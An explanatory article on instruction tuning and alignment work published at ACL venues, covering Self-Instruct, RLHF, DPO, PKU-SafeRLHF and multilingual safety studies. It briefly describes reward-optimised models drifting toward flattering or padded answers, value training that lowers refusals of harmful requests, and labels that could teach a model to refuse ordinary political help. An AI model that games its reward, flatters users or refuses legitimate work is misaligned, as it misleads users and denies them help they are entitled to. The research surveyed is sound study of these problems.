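# Instruction tuning and alignment methods at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences

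## What are instruction tuning and alignment, and what are the ACL venues?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This is called pretraining. Instruction tuning trains the model further on instructions paired with good responses, so that it does what a user asks. Alignment, as language researchers mostly use the word, is training that makes a model's behaviour match what people intend, prefer or value. Much of the work on both appears at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language.

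### From continuing text to carrying out requests

Suppose someone types "Translate into French: The library closes at six." into a model that has only been pretrained. On the web, a line like that often comes from a language worksheet, where another exercise follows it, so the model may well produce "Translate into French: The museum opens at nine." It may have learned enough French to translate the sentence, and sometimes it will, but pretraining rewarded likely continuations, and a second exercise is one of them. Users can get around the problem by making the answer the likely continuation, for instance by putting two finished translations before the one they want, though instruction tuning makes this mostly unnecessary.

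The training is much like pretraining. Developers collect many instructions, each paired with a good response, and the model learns to predict the response to each instruction one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the tasks are varied enough, the model also learns to follow kinds of instructions that weren't in the training pairs. The pairs are the expensive part because people write them slowly. Self-Instruct (2023), the best-known ACL paper on the subject, uses a language model to generate most of them.

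Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate one good response to each request, but doesn't teach it what would make another response worse. Many requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, also have no single right answer, and most people find it easier to choose between two drafts than to write an ideal one. The later stages of training use such comparisons.

The instruction-tuned model generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and people, or a model used in their place, pick the best one. The records of these choices are called preference data. Developers use them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. The purpose is to score responses that no person has read, which a reward model can do if it has learned these preferences well.

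Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train the language model. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, repeating these steps many thousands of times. The reward model only approximates people's judgement, so a language model optimised heavily for its scores will drift towards responses that score well but that people would not like, such as padded or flattering ones. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its instruction-tuned starting point.

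RLHF is cumbersome because it keeps several networks in memory and the language model has to generate new text throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the generation step. It trains the language model directly on the same preference data, raising the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against those of a frozen copy of the starting model. This is much like ordinary training on a fixed dataset. Instruction tuning normally still comes first, and somebody still has to judge responses. In its basic form, DPO learns only from responses already in the dataset, whereas RLHF keeps collecting scores on what the model currently writes. If the responses in the dataset came from a quite different model, DPO may end up adjusting behaviour that the model being trained rarely shows.

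### Three meanings of "alignment"

These methods work the same way whatever the preference labels record. Training makes the model more useful if annotators choose the more useful response, or more cautious if they choose the more cautious one. The target of alignment therefore depends on the annotators' instructions, and papers at ACL conferences use "aligned" in at least three different senses.

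One meaning of alignment is following instructions. Self-Instruct uses the word this way in its subtitle, "Aligning Language Models with Self-Generated Instructions". An aligned model in this sense does the task it is given, and success is fairly easy to check, at least for tasks like translation.

Another is matching people's preferences or values, which makes it important whose they are. Verena Rieser of Google DeepMind gave a keynote called "Whose Gold? Re-imagining Alignment for Truly Beneficial AI" at the association's 2025 meeting (ACL, *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2025); "gold" is NLP jargon for the human labels that researchers treat as correct. Some of this work concerns "cultural alignment", roughly whether a model's answers fit the values of a particular society. In *Break the Checkbox*, Mohsinul Kabir and colleagues (2025) dispute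 the usual way of measuring it, which is to ask questions with a fixed set of answers. Preferences are also not quite the same as values, since someone can prefer the wittier of two responses without any value being at stake.

Alignment can also mean avoiding harm, which is more exactly called "safety alignment". *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense for a dataset of 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs, with safety labels that cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, because a response can have one quality without the other. Clear directions for making a poison are helpful to the person who asked but still harmful, while a flat refusal to explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix does no direct harm but helps no one. If annotators had to give one verdict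 on "the better response", they would trade the two qualities off without stating how, and the reward model would learn that trade-off.

A good result on one kind of alignment is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model that follows every instruction will also follow dangerous ones. Even if a model reliably refuses dangerous requests, it may still reflect the values of annotators from one country.

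### The conferences and what they publish

The association's annual meeting is also called ACL. Regional chapters run NAACL in North America, EACL in Europe and AACL in Asia and the Pacific. A special interest group runs EMNLP, the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, which began as a workshop with 14 papers. Dirk Hovy, general chair of the thirtieth edition, notes in ACL's *The 2025 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2025) that it accepted more than 3,000 papers.

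A paper "at ACL" may have appeared in any of several places. The main conference is the most selective. Findings is a companion volume for papers that passed review but were not selected for the main conference. The EMNLP 2025 chairs describe them as "solid work with sufficient substance, quality and novelty", and ACL's organisers consider papers for Findings automatically. Workshops are smaller meetings on one topic, attached to a conference, and their organisers choose the papers. There are also tracks for students, industry and software demonstrations. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of invented references in NLP papers, counts 4,510 papers from ACL 2025, including 1,699 (38%) from the main conference, 1,387 from Findings and 1,165 from workshops.

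Nearly all of these papers are in the ACL Anthology, the association's free archive. Each paper's Anthology identifier shows where it appeared. For example, the PKU-SafeRLHF paper is 2025.acl-long.1544, meaning it was a long paper at the 2025 main conference. Identifiers for Findings papers have "findings" after the year.

### How review works

The ACL conferences split up the jobs of collecting submissions, reviewing them and deciding which to accept, whereas most conferences do all three themselves. ACL Rolling Review's *2022Q1 Reports* (2022) recounts that the association's executive convened a committee on peer review in late 2019 and early 2020, because submissions were growing exponentially and the committee suspected that authors were sending the same rejected papers to one conference after another. The outcome was ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a shared reviewing service that started in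 2021. According to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Status Report* (2021), it promised a single reviewer pool and more consistent reviewing.

Authors submit a paper to ARR in one of several cycles a year. Reviewers, who do not know the authors' names, write reports, and an area chair summarizes them in a meta-review. The chairs of the 2025 conferences ensured that each paper had at least three reports. The authors can then revise the paper and go through another cycle, or "commit" it with its reviews to a particular conference. That conference's senior area chairs make recommendations and its program chairs decide whether to accept the paper, while the reviews stay private.

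The table gives the results for three recent conferences. The 2026 figures come from the chairs' messages in ACL's *The 64th Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2026), and the percentages are as the chairs reported them.

| Conference | Submissions | Main conference | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2025 | 8,360 | 1,699 (20.3%) | 1,392 (16.7%) |
| EMNLP 2025 | 8,174 | 1,811 (22.2%) | 1,417 (17.3%) |
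| ACL 2026 | 12,148 | 2,296 (18.9%) | 2,163 (17.8%) |

ACL submissions grew by 45% in a single year. The split system makes it unclear what counts as a submission to ACL, so the percentages need some care. The 12,148 submissions include all 10,518 papers in ARR's January 2026 cycle, many of which were never committed to the conference. Senior area chairs considered 6,564 committed papers, of which about 35% reached the main conference and another 33% went into Findings. Selection at that stage was much less strict than the 18.9% main-conference rate for all submissions suggests, although discouraging reviews had presumably already kept many weak papers from being committed.

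Acceptance also doesn't guarantee that anyone checked everything in a paper. In the final checks before publication, the ACL 2026 chairs found more than 100 accepted papers that cited nonexistent literature, and rejected them. The load on reviewers has also become severe. The May 2026 cycle of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) drew 17,087 papers for 10,636 reviewers, and 38% of the papers came from authors with no available publication record. Under ARR's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), in force since October, a paper is guaranteed review only if its authors provide a qualified person to serve as reviewer or chair. The rest enter a lottery for the remaining review capacity.

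### The "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" area

Every submission to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) names a topic area, which helps steer it to suitable area chairs and reviewers, according to ARR's *Peer review process participants*. The ACL 2026 call for papers lists "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" (large language models) among these areas. This is a recent addition. In April 2024, none of ARR's 26 areas was for safety or alignment, so an author with a paper on safety alignment had to pick whichever area seemed closest. According to *Area Keywords at ARR*, red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its faults) belonged under Language Modeling, "values and culture" under Human-Centered NLP, and the mitigation of model bias under Ethics, Bias, and Fairness.

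The area seems to have first appeared with EMNLP 2025. EMNLP's organisers put it first in the list of topics in their 2025 call, which had a May submission deadline. The call for ACL's 63rd Annual Meeting, which had a February deadline, did not list it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025), the editors revised the area keywords with the EMNLP chairs for the May 2025 cycle, which is probably when authors could first choose the new area. The conferences already covered the subject by then, and ACL 2025 included Rieser's keynote, a panel on LLM alignment and the PKU-SafeRLHF paper without having a dedicated area.

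The number of papers the area drew is harder to establish. The chairs of EMNLP 2025 and ACL 2026 reported submission numbers for their special themes (124 at ACL 2026, on explainability) but gave none for safety and alignment. The closest available evidence is the number of senior area chairs. EMNLP 2025 assigned five of its 168 to the area, the same number as to Ethics, Bias, and Fairness, and twelve to AI/LLM Agents. These numbers suggest a mid-sized area, but they are weak evidence because chairs' workloads vary.

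The "Safety and Alignment in LLMs" area may also prove short-lived. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* for 2026 lists "LLM Security" instead, a narrower label that does not obviously cover work on preferences or values. AACL-IJCNLP, the Asia-Pacific meeting, kept the area for 2026, but its topics begin in the same order as EMNLP's 2025 list, so the organisers may have reused the older text. By late 2026 the shared list at ACL Rolling Review had neither area. Searching titles and abstracts is a better way to count alignment papers at ACL venues than relying on the area, because the area has existed for only part of the period and a paper on safety in Swahili, for example, could have gone to the multilingual area.

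## How do ACL papers produce the instructions and preferences that models are trained on?

In two ACL papers, researchers shifted much of the work of producing training data to language models. In Self-Instruct, people wrote only a small set of starting examples. In PKU-SafeRLHF, models wrote most of the prompts and all of the responses, but paid workers judged the responses.

### The Self-Instruct loop

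Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) began *Self-Instruct* with 175 tasks that they and their labmates at the University of Washington had written, each with an instruction and one worked example. They generated the rest of the training data with the plain pretrained version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. It could barely follow instructions, so they wrote every request as text for it to continue.

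To get new tasks, the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt that began "Come up with a series of tasks:", listed eight existing tasks by number and ended with "Task 9:", so that the natural continuation was another task. Six of the eight were seed tasks written by humans, and two were tasks GPT-3 had generated earlier, which added variety. One instruction that GPT-3 produced was "Classify whether the user is satisfied with the service."

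With the next prompt, the model decides whether a new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small, fixed set of answers. The prompt contains 31 seed tasks, each marked yes or no, followed by the new task. Here the right answer is yes, because the task has only two possible answers, that the user is satisfied or that the user is not.

The order in which GPT-3 writes an example depends on whether the task is classification. For most tasks, it writes an input and then the output. With classification tasks, this order tended to produce inputs that all had the same label. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order for classification, so that GPT-3 first writes a label, such as "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied", and then a customer-service dialogue to fit it.

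A filter then removes near-duplicates by admitting a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L with every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order (gaps allowed) and combines the fractions of each text that the sequence covers. The satisfaction task narrowly passes. One of the seeds reads "Given a dialogue, classify whether the user is satisfied with the service", followed by a sentence that names the two permitted answers. All nine words of GPT-3's version appear in order in that 19-word seed, which gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.64. The filter catches close copies, but it can accept a seed with a sentence removed as a new task. Many other generated instructions shared little wording with any seed.

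Simple rules remove other failures, such as tasks that mention images and outputs that just copy the input. The remaining instructions go back into the pool, and the process repeats. The researchers then fine-tuned the same GPT-3 model on the data it had generated. Generating the data cost about $600, and fine-tuning cost $338.

The loop yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, each an input paired with its output. One author checked one instance for each of 200 random instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input suited it in 79%, but the output was correct in only 58%. All three were right in 54%, and the failures included GPT-3 answering "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python.

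Wang and colleagues mainly tested the model on the 119 test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of NLP tasks with written definitions, and scored answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers. Plain GPT-3 scored 6.8 and the tuned version 39.9. InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had tuned with human-written demonstrations and private user data, scored 40.8. The researchers also wrote 252 instructions closer to everyday use, such as drafting emails, and two of them rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. When answers with minor flaws counted as successes, the tuned GPT-3 came within 5 points of InstructGPT-001. This result cost under $1,000 in late 2022, although OpenAI's 002 and 003 versions were already stronger.

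### How much did the generated data teach?

Wang and colleagues call the method "almost annotation-free", which is fair for the training data, since people wrote 175 examples out of more than 82,000. But the result improved by 10 points when the researchers had InstructGPT-003 rewrite all the outputs and trained GPT-3 on those instead. InstructGPT-003's abilities came partly from human annotation, so the better version of the method relies indirectly on annotation that OpenAI had already paid for.

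Most people who took up the idea collected examples from a model that someone else had already instruction-tuned. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seeds and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (also called InstructGPT-003) write 52,000 examples for under $500. Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, tuned on these examples, beat text-davinci-003 in 90 of 179 blind comparisons. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2023), from the same ACL meeting as Self-Instruct, also used an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, collecting 64,000 examples "with virtually no human labor".

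A good part of the 33-point gain may come from learning to give a short answer and stop. Plain GPT-3 did so badly partly because it rambled, and ROUGE-L penalises every superfluous word. T5-LM, a much smaller model that also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7 on the same test. The effect of data size also supports this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the improvement levelled off after some hundreds of training instructions, which is enough to teach a format but probably not much else. On the 252 everyday instructions, it continued until about 16,000 training instructions, so the model was presumably learning something more there.

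Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested the format explanation. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on Super-NaturalInstructions with the task definitions removed, except for the list of permitted labels in classification tasks. The model did almost as well as one trained on the full definitions. With very little training data per task, a model got 43% of classification answers exactly right, while guessing at random among the permitted labels got 42.6%. With 200 examples per task the model reached 52%, so it learned somewhat more than the format.

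These experiments used human-written tasks and small models, so they apply to Self-Instruct only indirectly. Kung and Peng also tested Alpaca, which is more closely related to Self-Instruct. Without proper definitions, Alpaca's score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks that call for free text but by only about 3 points on classification, so it evidently uses the instruction when it has to generate text.

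The original Self-Instruct data did poorly in a later comparison with the same first author. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on each of 12 instruction datasets. The Self-Instruct data lowered the model's score on all five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, multilingual reading and coding. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the score fell from 42.3% to 30.4%, where guessing would get 25%. On open-ended requests, GPT-4 as judge preferred the model's answers to text-davinci-003's only 5.0% of the time, compared with 21.9% after tuning on Alpaca's data and 70.5% after tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared.

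GPT-4 favoured long, varied answers in that study, and outputs in the Self-Instruct data averaged 29 tokens against ShareGPT's 358, so the preference gap is probably exaggerated. Length can't explain Self-Instruct's MMLU result, though. Alpaca's data, which came from the same seeds and a similar pipeline, raised the MMLU score to 45.0%. The most likely cause of the Self-Instruct result is plain GPT-3's wrong answers, which a newer model had little to gain from imitating.

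### Synthetic instructions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still generate instructions by showing a model some tasks and asking for more, though now often as a baseline for newer methods. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses it this way in a study of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train repeatedly on generated text. The prompt no longer has to present the request as an unfinished list. It asks directly for a given number of instructions in the style of the examples, without duplicates.

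Other researchers start from documents. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) took human-written web passages and had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer. The model then selected the best pairs. The outputs, which were the weakest part of Self-Instruct, are therefore human text. WebR, a 2025 method described in *Optimsyn* (2026), treats a web page either as the response or as the source of the instruction. *FineInstructions* (2026) extends the approach to pretraining scale, so a model can train on instructions and answers from the start.

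Filtering has changed more. Self-Instruct's rules could detect repeated instructions but not wrong answers, which were its main problem. *FineInstructions* uses a small judge model to grade each pair from 1 to 5 and keeps pairs graded 4 or higher, which also removes answers that the source document doesn't support. *DS²-Instruct* (2026), a method for specialist subjects, has the model answer each instruction several times. It discards instructions whose answers diverge too much and keeps the most common answer for the rest. This suits questions with one short answer but is little help with open-ended writing, such as a letter of condolence. It also keeps a wrong answer when the model makes the same mistake consistently.

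Both filters assess each pair on its own, but a correct example may not help a model that can already produce the answer. *Optimsyn* therefore uses a training signal from the model being trained to adjust the rubrics for generating examples, so that the examples improve that model. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) focuses on how responses are generated and works with instructions from any source.

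### Who judged the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF?

Alpaca's 52,000 examples also helped produce preference data. Ji and colleagues tuned several Llama models on them to build the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, wrote 63.6% of the dataset's prompts, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored wrote another 14%. Three smaller Llama models wrote the responses. For each kind of harm, the researchers supplied 30 example questions and a safety guideline for the new questions to violate.

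The project paid 28 full-time annotators roughly $8 to $9 an hour, more than twice Beijing's minimum wage, to do the judging. They first labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any of the 19 categories, which range from insults and copyright to human trafficking. A dangerous question with a harmless answer counts as safe.

Unsafe pairs also received one of three severity levels. Harm is minor if people can deal with it themselves, moderate if it requires the authorities or professionals, and severe if it threatens whole groups and requires a national or international response. Of the unsafe pairs, 72.5% were moderate. Some harm categories overlap, especially economic crime and white-collar crime.

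Ji and colleagues had found in an earlier project that even well-trained annotators were inconsistent, so this time GPT-4 suggested labels with an analysis, which the annotators considered before deciding. GPT-4, an eight-person quality team and the researchers then checked samples. The researchers report that agreement between any two of the four, counting the annotators, ranged from 82.3% to 86.2%, and that annotators agreed with researchers 83.8% of the time.

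These raw percentages don't account for chance agreement. Two people guessing on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question would agree half the time. The annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, so their agreement with it isn't independent evidence. But that agreement was the lowest of all the figures, so the annotators clearly didn't just copy the suggestions.

After assigning the safety labels, the annotators compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One prompt requests a way to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses comply, and both count as severe harm. The annotators judged response A more helpful because it is more detailed, but judged response B less harmful. If they had given one overall label, a vote for A would have rewarded detailed hacking advice, while a vote for B might have trained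 the reward model to favor vague responses. A single label also wouldn't distinguish this conflict from a case where the two criteria agree, such as a prompt about bribing an official, where the response that warned against it and suggested a lawyer won on both.

### From a comparison to a score

A reward model has to turn such comparisons into scores. Ji and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

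P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose annotators preferred A, and the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotators' choice, here −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and little on pairs where the preferred response already scores much higher.

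Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of −7 and −8 give the same result as 2 and 1, so a reward model trained this way can rank two responses without indicating whether either is acceptable. As the database example shows, this is a serious problem for safety. Ji and colleagues address it by training a separate cost model, which scores harm and also learns from the safety labels to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. When they compared its scores with human safety ratings, zero was close to the boundary between the responses people rated safe and unsafe.

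They then trained three Alpaca models with each kind of label. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won against its starting version.

| Model | One label: helpfulness | One label: harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 86.1% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 88.6% | 87.4% | 94.0% |
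| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better throughout, though for Alpaca 1 the difference in harmlessness is negligible. But the models with one label were trained with ordinary RLHF, and those with separate labels with a version that raises helpfulness and penalises harm with an adjustable weight, so the table can't show how much the labels contributed by themselves.

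Researchers have kept using PKU-SafeRLHF, though not always for the conflicts it records between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 10,000-example version to train for several goals at once. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measures success partly with reward and cost models trained on the dataset. These models would share any quirks of its annotators. The paper also uses GPT-4o and a toxicity scorer as outside judges. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) keeps only benign entries on which helpfulness and harmlessness agree. That leaves fewer than 10,000 of 83,400 entries and removes the conflicting cases, for which separate labels are most useful.

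Separate labels also don't settle what counts as harm. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their data is mainly in English and that sensitivity to harmful content differs between regions. In their definitions, the examples of severe harm under "Endangering National Security" include organising regional independence, alongside terrorist attacks on national leaders. They also describe one of the sample questions for the prompt-writing model, about promoting a political movement for a region's independence, as potentially hazardous. But campaigning for independence is ordinary, legal politics in Scotland or Quebec, and a model trained on these labels could learn to refuse to help with it.

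## What do ACL studies find about models' values and their safety in other languages?

Training a model on preference data such as PKU-SafeRLHF may change it in ways that the data's labels don't cover. Two ACL papers looked for such side effects in English. Others tested whether safety training still works when the user writes in another language, such as Javanese or Thai.

### Two tests for racial bias with opposite results

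*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B for racial stereotypes before and after alignment, using two kinds of question. An explicit question states an association, such as that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", and asks how far the model agrees. An implicit question gives the model the same words and asks it to pair them. Psychologists use similar word-association tests to detect attitudes that people might deny if asked directly. The 9,232 prompts covered stereotypes linking Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons.

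Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on the implicit questions, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

This seems to be because "black" and "white" can also be plain colours. When the prompt said the words were colours, the aligned model's score hardly changed (93.6%). When Sun and colleagues replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, slightly against the stereotype.

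Sun and colleagues then examined the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B, which are the lists of numbers that represent each word at each layer. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or color. They scored how much further this moved the model towards "color" than towards "race". The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the original prompts were openly about colors (0.189). Names gave −0.345, a clear shift towards race. The unaligned model stayed near zero, favoring neither reading. Sun and colleagues infer that the aligned model has learned to be careful about race, but that ambiguous words don't trigger this caution.

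If that is right, making the model represent race more strongly should reduce the bias. They tried two ways of doing this. Replacing the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples, in which ambiguous questions about black and white received answers about race, reduced them to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers worked equally well and produced fewer responses without a clear answer than training all layers did (3.7% against 16.8%). Most earlier methods instead try to remove bias-related concepts from the model.

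The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret than the activation result because some of the 431 answers describe discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to discuss unfairness as well as to recognize race. The 8B model was also an odd choice for explaining why a model looks unbiased on explicit tests, since its aligned version still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit questions.

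The pairing test may also measure something other than racial prejudice. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, but a model that takes "black" as a colour may only be repeating the symbolism of phrases like "black mood". The result with names suggests that the aligned model doesn't apply the stereotype to people it recognises as Black. There is good evidence that alignment made this model less likely to interpret ambiguous words as racial, but much weaker evidence that it made the model more prejudiced.

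### Training towards one value at a time

Comparing a model before and after alignment doesn't show which part of the training caused a change. Arora, Schluter and colleagues therefore trained models towards single values in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Findings of ACL 2026).

Arora and colleagues took four preference datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, and had a language model list the values that each response expressed. For each of 15 values, including honesty, creativity and deception, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it. They treated that response as the preferred one, even if the original label favoured the other. In more than half of the 31,483 honesty pairs, the response labelled as honest had originally been rejected. They then used DPO to train eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters on each set of pairs.

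Training alone had little effect on models that were already instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned Mistral model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its responses before training and 4.5% after. A system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) asking for the value raised this to 42.9% without training and 48.8% with it. The researchers measured most side effects with training and the prompt combined, so the prompt may have caused much of what they found in the instruction-tuned models.

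The main finding is that changing one of a model's values also changes others. Models pushed towards creativity also expressed innovation, and those pushed towards justice also expressed fairness. *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems* (2026) likewise reports correlated values, such as privacy and respect, in eight models whose value rankings researchers tried to shift by prompting.

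Some of the side effects matter for safety. When Arora and colleagues gave the models 500 harmful instructions, empathy, honesty and legality increased refusals, while deception and violence reduced them. Creativity sounds harmless but reduced refusals more than either deception or violence. All 15 values also made responses more empathetic and validating. The paper calls this sycophancy, but the benchmark measures humanlike language, such as claims to share the user's feelings, and doesn't test whether the model agrees with false statements. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose slightly for two of the three fully instruction-tuned models.

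The value labels are noisy. Human annotators found the target value in about 77% of the responses they checked, but in only 38% when that value was empathy, perhaps because they expect any chatbot to sound empathetic. The model that labelled the training data also counted the values in the trained models' responses, so its mistakes could appear on both sides of the comparison.

How researchers ask about values also affects what they find. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2026), the values inferred from five models' short and long answers correlated only weakly, and alignment improved this consistency only modestly. Short questionnaire answers may therefore not reliably indicate the values a model expresses in an essay.

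### How much of the safety research is in English?

All of these experiments on values were, or seem to have been, in English, which is typical of safety research at ACL venues. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (EMNLP 2025), Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed work from 2020 to 2024. They searched the abstracts of papers at ACL conferences and workshops for "safe" and "safety", read the nearly 300 papers they found, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models, which left a little over 200.

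The researchers coded each remaining paper by topic and by whether it studied only English, one other language, or several languages. If a paper didn't name its languages, the researchers inferred them from its datasets. Pairs of coders who labelled the same papers agreed well, with average scores from 0.80 to 0.96, although each pair shared only 20 papers.

English-only papers outnumbered all the others combined by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The number of papers on other languages grew too, but more slowly. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, usually in papers that covered several languages. Afrikaans appeared in one paper, along with about 30 other languages, so that paper could cover little that is specific to Afrikaans. Papers on a single language other than English were more likely than English-only papers to appear at workshops.

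Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never mentioned that they were about English, while every paper on other languages named those languages. The omission matters because a reader who sees that a method "makes language models safer" may assume that it works in every language the model can write.

The keyword search probably missed many relevant papers. A paper on hate speech in Hindi or stereotypes in Arabic could easily leave "safe" and "safety" out of its abstract. If researchers on other languages tend to write about "offensive language" or "toxicity" instead, the review overstates the gap, though the gap is so large that missing keywords probably don't explain all of it. The review also covers only published papers, so it can't show whether reviewers reject studies of single languages more often or researchers submit fewer of them.

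Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and testing in several languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that four widely used models were less safe in every other language tested than in English. Average scores can hide serious failures. In that study, the open model Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across its languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

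### Why safety training may not carry over

A model may fail to refuse a dangerous request in Hausa if it was trained on too little Hausa text to recognise the danger. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this in two stages. They first translated a set of harmful English requests into 18 other languages and gave them to GPT-4. Half the languages were high-resource, such as French and Chinese, with plenty of digital text for training, and half were low-resource, with little.

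Among GPT-4's responses that addressed the request, 0% to 2% were harmful in the high-resource languages, compared with 25% to 38% in the low-resource ones. GPT-4 also responded off topic more often in the low-resource languages, which made it less useful there.

In the second stage, Shen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 themselves. They translated a dataset of safety examples and preferences into nine languages, so the model had equal amounts of data in each language, including English. They compared supervised training on good responses with RLHF and with Meta's chat version of LLaMA-2. The table shows the share of harmful responses, averaged over five languages of each kind.

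| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Supervised training in all ten languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF in all ten languages | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Every kind of safety training widened the gap, from 3 points to more than 10. RLHF did worst partly because its reward model was no better than guessing in the low-resource languages. It picked the better of two responses 49.4% of the time in those languages, compared with 63.3% in high-resource ones. Training on data in a single low-resource language didn't help either.

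Shen and colleagues conclude that the problem starts in pretraining, since equal amounts of safety data gave such unequal results. This is plausible, but their direct test was weak. They gave the same supervised training to ALMA, a version of LLaMA-2 with extra pretraining in several languages. Harmful responses fell by another 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pretraining didn't narrow the gap.

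Poor training data could also explain part of the result. A fairly small translation model produced all the training examples in other languages, and its translations were probably worst in the low-resource ones. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of a model's poor knowledge of Igbo from the effect of poorly written Igbo training examples. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) list both uneven pretraining and too little preference data from native speakers as causes. They also describe work on Hindi in which 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

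Even a perfect translation of an English safety dataset can miss what is harmful locally. For example, the dataset is unlikely to include "banana" as an insult, which Yong and colleagues note can be used in South-East Asia for someone of Asian descent who is seen as having adopted Western ways.

### Does IndoSafety contradict this?

*IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents a safety dataset for Indonesia and reports much better results from training. Of its 2,514 prompts, 1,042 concern local matters such as religion, ethnic groups, traditional practices and the supernatural. The researchers wrote 321 of these by hand and had a language model generate the rest from them. The other prompts are translations of existing English ones, which a native speaker edited to fit Indonesia, for example by replacing "social security number" with the Indonesian identity number.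 People who know the language and culture checked all the data.

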